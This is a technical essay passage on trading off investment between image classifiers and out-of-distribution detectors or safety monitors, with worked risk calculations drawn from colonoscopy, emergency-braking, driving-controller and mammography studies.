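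S₁/m₁ = S₂/m₂,

unless one component has the lower return even on its first dollar, in which case it should get nothing.

The two ratios usually move together as the team puts in more effort, because each further point of accuracy tends to take more work than the last. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) note in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* that better performance from a deep network often requires exponential growth in training data.

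Suppose that the first detector point costs $20,000, the first classifier point costs $50,000, and each later point in a component costs 10 percent more than the one before. The hospital sees 10,000 patients a year, so a detector point saves $166,000 a year and a classifier point saves $302,000. The first detector point returns $8.30 per dollar in its first year, and the first classifier point returns $6.04. The fourth detector point still returns $6.24, but the fifth would return only $5.67. The team should buy four detector points, then one classifier point, and then alternate. (The savings per point stay constant throughout because, at a shift rate of one half, the interactions between the two components cancel.)

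The rule can mislead if each additional unit of spending brings a larger return than the last, as happens at first with a detector that starts out useless. In that case the team has to compare whole projects.

The number of inputs determines how much to spend in total. With 1,000 patients a year instead of 10,000, the first detector point takes 1.2 years to repay its $20,000 and the first classifier point takes 1.7 years to repay its $50,000. Volume doesn't change the order in which the points repay their costs, as long as the team pays each cost only once. If a better detector also needs an extra dollar of computing per patient, the team has to subtract that dollar from the saving per patient.

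Most of the $166,000 is medical spending that patients and insurers avoid in later years, so little of it reaches the developer's budget. It is also a saving only at a hospital that already uses the system. At the starting point used earlier, the system costs $165 more per patient than a clinician, so a hospital that relies on clinicians would gain nothing from the first nine points of detector improvement unless it also retuned the threshold.

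### Two components on one processor

Computing time can be the scarce resource in a car. Heyn and colleagues interviewed ten people who work on machine learning for critical systems, mostly in companies. One, a developer of automated driving, said that cars have little computing power to spare, so a monitor must use very little of it or run on a separate device. The developer also said that passing a model's detections through a second check lowers the share of real objects that the system reports.

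Yuhas and Easwaran measured this competition in their simulated emergency-braking system. The car brakes if the classifier, a small version of the YOLO network, finds a vehicle or pedestrian in an image, or if the detector flags the image as unfamiliar. They added artificial rain to images from a driving simulator, at ten levels from 0 to 90 percent. They counted images with more than 10 percent rain as shifted, because the classifier began to do worse at about that level. The two networks ran in turn on the graphics processor of a small computer with 2 GB of memory. At 4 Hz a new image arrives every 250 milliseconds, and the system discards any answer that isn't ready by then.

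To calculate the risk, Yuhas and Easwaran used a fault tree, which starts from a failure and works backwards to the events that could cause it. The system can fail in two ways. If it doesn't brake for an obstacle, the car may hit something head-on, so this failure has a severity of 3. If it brakes for nothing, another car may hit it from behind, which has a severity of 1. Hence

R = 3 × P(obstacle, no braking) + 1 × P(no obstacle, braking).

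The system fails to brake for an obstacle only if neither component triggers braking, because each gives a wrong or late answer. A single false alarm from either component is enough to make it brake needlessly. Adding a detector therefore makes missed obstacles less likely and needless braking more likely. Suppose the classifier has found nothing in an image, and q is the probability that an obstacle is there anyway. Not braking has an expected loss of 3q and braking has one of 1 − q, so a flag from the detector lowers risk only if q is above one quarter.

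The researchers could vary the size of the image given to each network, the type of detector and both thresholds. A larger image makes objects easier to recognize but takes longer to process. For the Bayesian optimization described earlier, they divided the range of image sizes into four regions and searched each separately, to reduce the chance of getting stuck at a local optimum. Optimizing the thresholds took little computation because the researchers could test every setting on saved scores without running the networks again. The search found the lowest-risk design within 30 rounds in three quarters of the trials, faster than a grid search.

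| | Classifier alone, 4 Hz | Both, 4 Hz | Both, 3 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk found | 0.634 | 0.210 | 0.274 |
| Classifier's image, pixels | 192 × 192 | 160 × 160 | 384 × 384 |
| Detector's image, pixels | none | 64 × 64 | 16 × 16 |
| Share of time the processor is busy | 93% | 92% | 66% |

At 4 Hz, the best combined design gives the classifier an image with 31 percent fewer pixels than it would have on its own. The time saved goes to the detector, where it lowers risk much more. The paper's abstract gives the risk reduction as 42.3 percent, but that figure matches the absolute difference, 0.6337 − 0.2104 = 0.4233. The relative reduction is about 67 percent.

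No design was feasible at 5 Hz. The extra time at 3 Hz did not help either, and Yuhas and Easwaran conclude that network accuracy was then the limit. The higher risk at 3 Hz is odd, since the 4 Hz design would also fit into the longer interval. Randomness in training and searching may explain part of the difference, and so may late answers, because a late answer can't cause a false alarm. When risk is counted per second instead of per image, the two combined designs are about equal, at 0.84 and 0.82.

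The study's setup favours the detector in two ways. First, eight of the ten rain levels count as shifted, so the shift rate was 0.8 if the test images had the same mix as the whole collection. A detector is worth less when shifted inputs are rarer. Second, the researchers knew the shift would be rain, so the best-performing type of detector could use the internal variable that responded most strongly to it. A team facing an unknown shift could not choose the variable this way. The comparison also holds computing time fixed but leaves out the work of developing and maintaining a second network.

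### The price of a lower miss rate

*Removable Defects*, the 2026 preprint on escalation thresholds, argues that detection is cheap to improve. Suppose a detector takes n independent measurements of an input, which follow one known distribution if the input is safe and another if it is dangerous. With the false-alarm rate capped, a standard result called the Chernoff–Stein lemma gives the lowest achievable miss rate, 1 − t, as roughly

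1 − t ≈ e^(−nD), so that n ≈ ln[1/(1 − t)]/D,

where D measures how different the two distributions are. Reducing misses from 10 percent to 1 percent takes as many extra measurements as reducing them from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. If the loss from a miss is L, the miss rate has to fall in proportion to 1/L to keep the expected loss constant, and the cost of the measurements then grows only with the logarithm of L.

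The ranking of the four accuracies changes if every halving of an error rate e costs the same amount. The cost of one more point is then proportional to 1/e, so the saving per dollar is proportional to the slope times e, which is the saving from making that accuracy perfect. In the colonoscopy system, this saving is largest for accuracy on shifted images and second largest for the detection rate. Accuracy on familiar images has the steepest slope but would be only the third-best use of the money.

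However, the logarithm does not show that detection takes less effort than classification. Choosing between two known categories is also a test between two distributions, so the same lemma applies to a classifier. *Removable Defects* states that solving an unfamiliar task takes far more effort than recognizing it, but does not derive this from a common model of effort. It also contains no measured data. A real detector may also be unable to get independent measurements. If a colonoscopy camera is blurred, the next frame is blurred in the same way.

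#### Labelled examples

The logarithmic growth applies to running a detector whose distributions are known. Training one takes more effort. If a detector misses none of n dangerous test examples, we can be 95 percent confident that its miss rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent therefore takes about 300 examples, and 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. A team that selects the detector from many candidates needs more, but *Removable Defects* proves the number still grows roughly in proportion to L, provided one of the candidates never misses a dangerous input in the categories the team has listed. Without such a candidate, the paper's bound grows with the square of L, so a loss ten times as large requires a hundred times as many examples.

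These examples are scarce because a well-run system sends dangerous inputs to the fallback before they cause failures. The paper suggests taking them from history, simulation or other systems' failures. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a detector that uses sound to find defects in industrial machines. Recordings of healthy machines are easy to collect, but defects are infrequent, so it is hard to collect a varied set of recordings from defective machines.

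Even when candidates are plentiful, labelling them can be slow. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) looked for shifted images in the validation set of ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They started from 2,597 images that earlier annotators could not place in any category. Two annotators examined each image using a description from a language model, a reverse image search and lists of similar categories, and a third joined them when they disagreed. Only 655 images showed something clearly outside the 1,000 categories. Another 962 belonged to one of the categories, and the annotators could not settle the remaining 980.

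#### When more spending cannot help

A detector that works from the classifier's internal representation has a ceiling. Let V be the total variation distance between familiar and shifted inputs as the network represents them, which is 0 if they look identical and 1 if they never overlap. *Removable Defects* shows that the share of safe inputs a detector lets through can exceed the share of dangerous ones it lets through by at most V. Applied to familiar and shifted inputs, this means s − (1 − t) ≤ V, or

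(t + s)/2 ≤ (1 + V)/2.

A balanced accuracy of 0.75 is possible only if V is at least 0.5. If V is exactly 0.5, improving the scoring method cannot raise balanced accuracy above 0.75, and the team needs a different representation to exceed it. The same inequality limits a classifier that separates two categories using a representation in which they overlap.

A team may also lack access to the classifier's internals. One of Heyn and colleagues' interviewees could not see inside a network because the supplier would not reveal the details. Such a team may be unable to retrain the classifier or read its internal representation, which leaves only detectors that work from inputs and outputs.

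### Detecting attacks

For images that someone has altered to fool a network, detection is not much easier than classification. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves this by turning a detector into a classifier. Suppose a system classifies an original image correctly and, for every altered version within a distance ε, either flags it or still classifies it correctly. To classify an altered image at most ε/2 from the original:

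1. Run the system, and accept its answer if it doesn't flag the image.
2. If it does, search all images within ε/2 of the altered one for an image that the system doesn't flag, and use the answer for that image.

The search always succeeds, because the original image is within range and unflagged. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the system's answer for it must be correct. The resulting classifier therefore resists every alteration up to ε/2. Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust to ε/2 gives a detector robust to ε. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

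The search is far too slow to use in practice, but it needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that data rather than computing power seems to limit robust classifiers, so a claim of very good detection should be as surprising as a claim of very good classification at half the distance. He checked 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any then known. For example, the claim for one detector was 75 percent robust accuracy at a distance of 2.9 on a collection of small photographs. This implies a classifier with 75 percent robust accuracy at 1.45, but the best known classifier reached only 30 percent at that distance. Stronger attacks later broke many of these detectors.

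A team that expects attacks should therefore doubt any estimate that improving the detector takes much less effort than improving the classifier. The proof has little bearing on natural shift, because it requires each altered image to lie within a small distance of one that the system handles correctly, and an image from a new camera may be far from all such images. If an image shows an unknown category, every answer the classifier can give is wrong, so the only useful response is to flag it.

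### Learning from familiar inputs alone

Researchers have also asked whether a detector can learn to recognize shifted inputs without seeing any. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) prove several impossibility results but add that some of their conditions may not hold in practice. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) work out which further assumptions make learning possible. Familiar and shifted inputs do not overlap in any of the cases in the table. The last column shows whether one can say in advance how many examples are enough for a given error.

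| Further assumption | Can a detector learn? | Number of examples known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap wider than τ separates the two kinds | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a limited size |
| One kind has a smooth probability density | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a limited size |
| The familiar region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| The familiar region is convex and familiar inputs have a density | Yes | No |

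For the second row, the detector accepts an input if it lies within τ of a training example and flags everything else. It never misses a shifted input, since none can be that close to a familiar one. It raises false alarms on familiar inputs that are farther than τ from every training example, but these become rarer as the team collects more data.

A problem can be learnable but still impractical to solve. Suppose the familiar region is a cube with sides ten times as long as τ. Covering it with balls of radius τ takes a few dozen balls in two dimensions but billions in ten. An image has many thousands of dimensions, so this method is practical only if familiar images occupy a small part of that space or a network first reduces them to a few informative features. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work well because real data and standard tests have favourable properties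 of this kind.

### Recent progress

The size of the gap also matters in experiments. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç et al., 2026) uses OpenOOD, a standard set of tests that separates near shifts from far shifts. Near shifts resemble the familiar categories, and far shifts differ more.

Detectors have recently improved quickly on far shifts. *OODD* (2025) tests a detector that adapts during use, with CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, as the familiar data. It measures the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a random shifted image gets a more suspicious score than a random familiar one. The new method reached 93.6 percent on far shifts, compared with 82.4 percent for the next best. In the normal model from the previous section, this raises balanced accuracy from about 0.745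 to 0.86. A gain of that size would save about $190 per patient in the colonoscopy system. On near shifts, where the scores of shifted and familiar images overlap considerably, the new method also had the largest area under the curve, but another method missed fewer shifted images when the threshold let through 95 percent of familiar ones.

The images in Fi-ImageNet-1k are an extreme case of near shift, since each was once mistaken for a member of a familiar category. Rozumnyi and colleagues set each detector's threshold to let through 95 percent of familiar images, so s = 0.95. At that setting, no combination of network and detector detected more than 49 percent of the shifted images. For one strong network, the share missed by the best detector was only about a quarter as large on NINCO, an older test of near shift, as on Fi-ImageNet-1k. A team that uses a benchmark to estimate the effort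 needed to improve a detector by a point therefore needs a benchmark with the kind of shift it expects.

Label errors have made classifier progress hard to measure. Rozumnyi and colleagues cite an estimate that about 6 percent of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong, enough that correcting them changes how classifiers rank. If a hospital's test labels had as many errors, a team could pay for work to raise accuracy by several points and be unable to tell whether it had succeeded.

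The Fi-ImageNet-1k results also suggest that money for detection may be better spent on the network than on the detection method. With ResNet50, an older network trained only on ImageNet, the best of 21 methods found 20 percent of the shifted images. With DINOv3-7B, which was trained on a far larger collection, the best method found 36 percent. For either network, the best method beat the second-best by only two or three percentage points. The stronger network is publicly available, and the researchers had to train only a final layer, so its development cost to another team could be low. However, it is expensive to run, and its seven billion parameters would not fit on the 2 GB computer in the braking study.

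## When improving one component changes the other

Each slope measures how system risk changes when one accuracy changes and the others stay fixed, but retraining a classifier can change several at once. Many detectors calculate their scores from the classifier's internal representation or outputs, so retraining can raise accuracy on familiar inputs while also changing how many shifted inputs the detector flags. The components can also affect each other less directly, for example by sharing a processor, as in the emergency-braking study.

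### The total derivative

Suppose that retraining raises a_in slightly, and that t and s change by t′ and s′ for each unit of increase in a_in. By the chain rule, R changes at the rate

dR/da_in = ∂R/∂a_in + t′ ∂R/∂t + s′ ∂R/∂s.

This is the total derivative, which adds the direct slope in a_in to the two detector slopes, each multiplied by the detector's response to the new classifier. If a_out also changes, the sum needs another term of the same form.

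In the colonoscopy system, one more point of a_in saves $22.8 per patient directly, and one more point of t saves $14.0. If retraining raises both by a point, the total saving is $36.8. If it raises a_in by a point but lowers t by a point, the saving is only $8.8, and if t falls by more than about 1.6 points, retraining makes the system worse.

The event tree gives the slopes but not t′ or s′. To find those, the team has to retrain the classifier, run the detector with it and measure both rates again. Random variation in training can hide a small response.

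### A driving controller and its safety monitor

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested whether further training of one component can make a whole system less safe. They used a simulated car driven by a neural network, the controller. A separate safety monitor, a conventional program with no machine learning, used LiDAR (a laser sensor that measures distances) and triggered emergency braking if the car was about to hit something.

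The monitor looked for imminent collisions, not unfamiliar inputs, so it was not a detector in the sense used so far. The nearest equivalent of t is its coverage, the share of the controller's would-be crashes that it prevents. The arithmetic still carries over, because a crash happens only if the controller errs and the monitor fails to prevent the result:

crashes per km with the monitor = crashes per km without it × (1 − coverage).

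Engineers would like to estimate the two factors separately, since this takes much less testing than waiting for the rare crashes that neither component prevents. If coverage depended only on the monitor, they could also reuse the old coverage estimate whenever they retrained the controller.

Terrosi and colleagues saved the controller at five stages of training, C1 to C5. They took 150 starting points in a simulated city and gave each a route through 15 other locations. With four levels of traffic and four random seeds, this made 2,400 scenarios. Each controller first drove every scenario without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed the recorded runs with the monitor, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before a crash, because earlier braking could have changed the run so much that the car never met the hazard. This also meant the monitor could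 not cause a crash, as needless braking can on a real road.

The table gives the results with twice the usual number of vehicles.

| | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Coverage | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.2784 | 0.1725 | 0.2204 | 0.2133 | 0.2040 |

Without the monitor, C5 crashed 26 percent less often than C2. With the monitor, it crashed 18 percent more often. The increase of 0.0315 crashes per km has three parts:

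- the better controller, at the old coverage: −0.18 × 0.25 = −0.045;
- the lower coverage, at the old controller's crash rate: 0.69 × 0.15 = +0.1035;
- the interaction, because the lower coverage applies to fewer would-be crashes: −0.18 × 0.15 = −0.027.

The total derivative contains only the first two parts. It would give an increase of 0.0585 if applied to the whole step from C2 to C5, nearly twice the actual increase. Coverage could have fallen to about 0.66 before the car with C5 became less safe than the car with C2.

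C5 also did worse than C2 at the other three traffic levels when the monitor was on, though the increase at the usual level, from 0.120 to 0.125, could be due to rounding in the published figures. Averaged over all levels, the crash rate rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per km. Combining C5's own crash rate with the coverage measured for C2 would have predicted 0.107, 39 percent too low.

Terrosi and colleagues suggest that the controller learned to handle situations that the monitor could also handle, leaving mostly harder ones. That would explain the lower coverage, but not the higher crash rate. If training had only removed hazards, the crashes that the monitor cannot prevent would not have become more frequent. C5 must have got into some kinds of dangerous situation more often per kilometre than C2. One possible reason is that each run ended at the first crash, so C5 drove further and may have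 reached more difficult stretches of road.

The researchers present the result as proof that the effect exists, and make no claim about how common it is in real vehicles. Their car was far from roadworthy, since even C5 crashed about once every two kilometres without the monitor. Training also made the car safer overall, as C5 crashed less often than C1 when both had the monitor. But the researchers conclude that engineers can't assume the effect is absent, and should assess the controller and monitor together whenever the controller changes.

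Coverage fell even though the monitor's program and sensor stayed the same. Similarly, if the team retrained the classifier, a detector with its own network would keep the same t and s but might catch a smaller share of the classifier's errors.

### Errors that coincide

The formula for R depends on the independence condition, and we can measure departures from it. Let κ_out be the share of shifted inputs that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts, minus the share expected under independence, (1 − a_out)(1 − t). Let κ_in be the same difference for familiar inputs, where the expected share is (1 − a_in)s.

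With all four accuracies fixed, each extra accepted error means one fewer flagged error, one fewer accepted right answer and one more flagged right answer. The added cost is (c_err − r_wrong) + (r_right − c_ok), which is the K defined earlier. Hence

R = R_independent + K[pκ_out + (1 − p)κ_in].

In the colonoscopy system, a κ of 0.01 in either branch raises R by about $31 per patient, roughly as much as losing one point of classifier accuracy on all images. Given only the accuracies, κ_out could be anywhere from −0.17 to 0.08, which would make R up to $515 lower or $254 higher. Retraining a network could therefore change the risk considerably even if all four accuracies stayed the same.

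#### A precedent from breast screening

In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) studied coinciding errors in a system where a program and a person both examine mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. The program marks suspicious features, and the person decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. The model covers only patients who have cancer, so a failure is a missed cancer.

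Strigini and colleagues first modelled the program and the reader as two separate searchers. In that model, a cancer goes unnoticed only if both miss it, and the probability of this is the product of their miss rates plus a covariance. The covariance is positive if images that are hard for the program tend to be hard for the reader too. But the program's marks may change how the reader searches, so they replaced this model with a less restrictive one.

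The new model divides images into classes. For each class, let m be the probability that the program misses the cancer. Let h_f be the probability that the reader misses it when the program does, and h_s the probability that the reader misses it when the program finds it. The reader then misses the cancer with probability

h_s + m(h_f − h_s).

The difference h_f − h_s is the slope with respect to the program's miss rate. Strigini and colleagues call it an importance index and cite Birnbaum's work. If it is zero for some class of images, readers do equally well whether or not the program finds the cancer, so improving the program would not help with those images.

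Their example uses made-up figures of realistic size.

| | Easy images | Difficult images |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in practice | 90% | 10% |
| Program misses the cancer (m) | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses it when the program finds it (h_s) | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses it when the program misses it (h_f) | 18% | 90% |

Overall, readers miss 18.9 percent of cancers. If the program's miss rate on easy images fell to a tenth of what it is now, readers would still miss 18.7 percent. The same improvement on difficult images would lower the figure to 17.1 percent, although only a tenth of the cases are difficult. The program misses cancers more often on difficult images, and each miss there does more harm because readers depend on the program more. A calculation from the average miss rate and the average index ignores this link and gives 17.5 percent instead of 18.9.

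These slopes apply only if readers do not change their behaviour. Strigini and colleagues warn that readers may become less attentive as the program gets better. A rise of about two percentage points in readers' miss rates on easy images would cancel the whole benefit of the improvement on difficult images. However, fewer than 1 percent of the people screened have cancer and the program seldom misses one, so readers may not notice that it has improved. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini later reanalysed data from 50 readers who interpreted 180 mammograms with and without such a program, in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (2013). They note that computer aids may even make decisions worse, and that common assessment methods can miss this.

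The clinician who examines flagged colonoscopy images may struggle with the same images as the network. The published dollar figures assume that the clinician misses about 22 percent of polyps whether or not the network was right. If the clinician missed 40 percent of the polyps on images that the network gets wrong, a one-point improvement in t would save about $10 per patient instead of $14.

### Self-defeating improvements

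In many systems, one model uses another's output as its input. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) calls an improvement to the earlier model self-defeating if it makes a later model worse even after engineers retrain that later model on the new outputs. This excludes cases where the later model gets worse only because it was tuned to the old outputs, since retraining would fix those.

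Wu and colleagues found such improvements in a system that locates cars and pedestrians using two side-by-side cameras. One network estimates disparity, how far each point shifts between the left and right images. The system converts disparity into distance and builds a three-dimensional map, which other networks use to find cars and pedestrians. When the researchers trained a new disparity network to minimize errors in disparity instead of distance, the average disparity error fell from 1.28 to 1.21. They then retrained the car and pedestrian detectors. With one detector design, the score (average precision, out of 100) fell from 39.9 to 38.8 for cars and from 34.4 to 27.6 for pedestrians.

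The two losses probably had different causes. The new disparity network was better at short range but worse at long range, which probably hurt car detection because most of the cars were far away. The pedestrian test counted only people within 20 metres, where the new network was better, but the training examples also included distant pedestrians. Their shapes had probably become noisier, making it harder for the detector to learn what a pedestrian looks like.

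When the researchers trained the pedestrian detector only on nearby people, it scored better with the new disparity network (34.2) than with the old one (30.5). This still did not exceed the original score of 34.4, but a second detector design improved on its own original score.

A classifier and a detector that uses its internal representation form a similar chain. Wu and colleagues give the example of a network that separates cats from dogs. An improved version might represent all dogs in almost the same way, which still lets it tell dogs from cats but removes the information a later model needs to tell breeds apart. A detector meant to flag an unfamiliar breed would lose that information too. Wu and colleagues suggest calibrating a model's outputs or standardizing its internal features, so that the inputs to later models change less from one version to the next.

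Changes that are harmless one at a time can also be harmful together, and a team that tests each one separately would miss the harm. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a self-improving system that detects fake medical images. In one round the system adopted seven changes, each safe on its own, that together reversed the balance between its two kinds of error. It was then right on 94 percent of real images but only 72 percent of fakes, and ten more rounds did not fix this.

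### Classifier accuracy and shift detection

A better classifier can also improve the detector. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) trained networks on some categories of images and tested how well they detected images from other categories. On small standard collections, the correlation between classification accuracy and detection performance was 0.95. On the much larger ImageNet collection, it was 0.88 for new categories that resembled the known ones and 0.63 for less similar ones.

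Vaze and colleagues then used this link to improve detection. They trained a simple network for longer, varied its training images more and made other changes known to raise accuracy. The detector still used only the network's confidence in its answer. On one collection, the area under the ROC curve rose from 57.7 to 82.7 percent, or from about 0.55 to 0.75 in balanced accuracy under the normal model used earlier. If t and s improve this much with the classifier, the direct slope in a_in greatly understates the value of classifier work.

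Their explanation is that more accurate networks tend to be better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence is closer to how often they are right. A well-calibrated network should be less confident when it is likely to be wrong, and so perhaps also when an image shows something new. But calibration concerns images from the known categories, so it doesn't guarantee low confidence on anything else. The study deliberately left out other kinds of shift, such as a change of camera.

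Later studies support the link but show that it is weaker among the most accurate networks. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023) found rank correlations of 0.6 to 0.73 between accuracy and detection across many networks, but only 0.34 to 0.43 among the most accurate fifth. Some of this drop is expected, because correlations usually shrink when the range of accuracies is narrower. *ICONIC-444* (2026) found that accuracy and detection both fell with less training data, and that detection fell most on unfamiliar images that resembled familiar ones.

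To separate the effect of training from that of network design, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, compared 56 versions of a single design, ResNet-50, each trained differently on ImageNet. They tested each version with 21 detectors on eight sets of shifted images. Up to the standard version's accuracy of 76.2 percent, more accurate versions tended to be better at detection, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level the correlation was −0.08, so more accurate versions tended to be very slightly worse.

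A team with a well-trained network can therefore reasonably start by guessing that t′ and s′ are close to zero. But detectors differ widely around this average. The combination of training method and detector accounted for 21 percent of the variation in detection scores, far more than either one separately, so a team can't look up t′ for a new classifier without specifying the detector. The link also varies outside image recognition. On time-series data, *TS-OOD* (2025) found a strong correlation for detectors based on distance or density, but a weaker one for detectors based on the classifier's outputs.

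### Detectors built on the classifier

Retraining the classifier is most likely to affect detectors that use its outputs or internal features, because it changes the data they work with. Krumpl and colleagues found that some modern training methods, such as blending pairs of training images, compress the network's internal representations and narrow the range of its highest output scores, so familiar and shifted inputs overlap more. Performance drops most for detectors that rely on the outputs or on a specific pattern of activity in the network. ReAct, for example, clips unusually strong activations, so it performs well with standard training but much worse with methods that change those activations.

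The GRAM detector, which uses statistical patterns from many layers of the network, is more stable. Its detection score was on average only 1.7 points lower than with the standard network. For classifiers with advanced training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend either using detectors based on distances or such statistical patterns, or testing each combination separately.

A classifier can also represent familiar and shifted inputs in similar ways because its training never required it to tell them apart. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to recognize aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a distance-based detector could flag dogs. The area under the ROC curve was 0.537, barely better than chance, because the network represented cats and dogs similarly.

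Li and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the internal features of ImageNet networks, using labelled examples of both familiar and shifted images. Even with this advantage, which no real detector has, the classifier could not completely separate the two kinds. The overlap between them shrank with larger networks and more training data, but only slowly.

#### When dependence on the classifier helps

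A detector that depends on the classifier can also catch more of the classifier's errors. Krumpl and colleagues measured how well each detector separated right from wrong answers on familiar images. A detector that used the network's confidence had an area under the curve of 85 percent, and GRAM had 50 percent, no better than chance. GRAM therefore nearly satisfies the independence condition on familiar images, while the confidence-based detector has a negative κ_in, which lowers R.

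Suppose a colonoscopy detector let through 75 percent of familiar images and separated right from wrong answers on them as well as the confidence-based detector does. In the normal model, it would flag about 71 percent of the network's errors on those images, compared with 25 percent if its flags were independent of the errors. This would lower R by about $180 per patient. In a test of shift detection, all these flags count as false alarms, so GRAM could score better even where the confidence-based detector gives the lower risk.

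#### When a better detector harms the classifier

Work on the detector can also make the classifier worse. In outlier exposure, developers train the classifier to be uncertain about a set of unfamiliar images, so that its confidence becomes a better signal of shift. Li and colleagues found that this improved detection of most new categories they tested, but lowered accuracy on familiar images and cut accuracy on corrupted or otherwise altered images by more than 10 percent. In the colonoscopy system, losing ten points of a_out would cost $74 per patient. To offset that loss alone, t and s would each have to rise by about 4.5 points.

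Improving the classifier can also make the detector worse. Developers often design and train networks to give the same answer when an image is blurred or comes from a different hospital. Li and colleagues point out that when this succeeds, an output-based detector loses the signal it needs to notice the change. But if a_out rises enough, missing the change matters less. In the colonoscopy system, raising a_out from 0.33 to 0.74 saves $305 per patient and reduces the value of a point of t from $14.0 to $1.4. Even if t then fell from 0.75 to 0.25, which is no better than flagging at random when s is 0.75, R would rise by only about $70. A fall in t would do the most harm if all the shifted inputs came from new categories, because a_out would be zero and a point of t would be worth about $24.

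## When the inputs to the model are uncertain

The colonoscopy slopes depend on numbers that a hospital would know only roughly: how many of its images are shifted, how accurate the network is on them, and how reliably the detector flags them. An error in one of these numbers affects the choice of component only if it changes how the components rank.

### The shift rate at which the ranking changes

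Here a_in stays at 0.87 and t and s stay at 0.75, but the shift rate p varies. If a_out is 0.33, raising both detector rates by one point saves 28.0p + 5.2(1 − p) dollars per patient, and raising both classifier accuracies by one point saves 14.9p + 45.6(1 − p). The two savings are equal when p is about 0.75, so improving the detector saves more only when p is higher than that.

If a_out is 0.74, the detector's saving becomes 2.8p + 5.2(1 − p), which is below the classifier's at every shift rate. The detector can save more than the classifier in this comparison only if a_out is below about 0.54. The table gives the shift rates at which detector work saves more than classifier work, depending on which images the classifier work helps.

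| Classifier work raises | a_out = 0.33 | a_out = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|
| Both accuracies | p above 0.75 | never |
| Accuracy on familiar images only | p above 0.59 | p above 0.94 |
| Accuracy on shifted images only | any p | p below 0.30 |

In the bottom right cell, improving the detector is the better choice when shifted images are rare. A network with an a_out of 0.74 is almost as good as the clinician on shifted images, so flagging them has little benefit. Most of the detector's value then comes from letting familiar images through.

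### Two kinds of error in a_out

If the test on ETIS-Larib, the hardest collection, used about 200 images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(0.33 × 0.67/200), or about 0.033. The 95 percent interval for a_out is then about 0.265 to 0.395, and the corresponding range for the shift rate at which the ranking changes is 0.70 to 0.82. A hospital that knows its shifted images resemble ETIS-Larib can tolerate this uncertainty unless its shift rate is in or near that range.

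A hospital that doesn't know what its shifted images will look like faces much more uncertainty. The accuracies on the three shifted collections (0.33, 0.71 and 0.74) have a standard deviation of about 0.23, seven times the sampling error. Testing more images from the same medical centre reduces only the sampling error. To learn how much accuracy varies between centres, the team needs images from more centres, because three are barely enough to estimate a standard deviation.

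Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They suggest replacing the tree's right-or-wrong branches with several bands of expected accuracy, so that mild and severe shifts are no longer assigned the same accuracy. In their plots, the estimated risk of the system without a detector was well below the true risk when shifts were common. With the detector, the estimate stayed close to the true risk. In the formula for R, an error of 0.1 in a_out changes R by $610p without a detector but by only about $149p with one, because a clinician examines most of the affected images. This may explain the difference in the plots.

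### Estimating the shift rate from flags

Developers cannot learn the shift rate from training data. Fang and colleagues note that, without any shifted examples, the share of shifted inputs could be anything from 0 to almost 1. Once the system is in use, however, the detector's flags provide some information about the shift rate.

Let f be the share of inputs that the detector flags. Some of these are shifted inputs and some are false alarms, so

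f = tp + (1 − s)(1 − p).

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test:

p = (f − (1 − s)) / (t + s − 1).

If t and s are both 0.75 and the detector flags 40 percent of images, the estimated shift rate is (0.40 − 0.25)/0.50 = 0.30. But if s is really 0.70, the shift rate is (0.40 − 0.30)/0.45 = 0.22. A five-point error in the pass rate s therefore causes an error of about eight points in the estimated shift rate.

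The denominator also magnifies random variation. With t = s = 0.75, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.10 after 100 images and 0.03 after 1,000. A longer window makes the estimate more precise, but the estimate then takes longer to reflect a change such as a new camera. At these values of t and s, the estimate is negative if the detector flags fewer than 25 percent of images.

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues tested the estimator with artificial detectors whose t and s they set. When balanced accuracy was above about 0.75, the error in the estimated shift rate was typically within 0.1. With real detectors working on batches of 32 images, at least one detector per collection generally had an error below 0.1. The best polyp detector has a balanced accuracy of 0.75, at the edge of the range where the method works well. An error of 0.1 would not change the ranking at a shift rate of 0.5,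 but it could at 0.7.

Batches help only if every image in a batch is of the same kind. When the researchers mixed familiar and shifted images within batches, their estimates of the network's accuracy had much larger errors, and judging images one at a time worked better.

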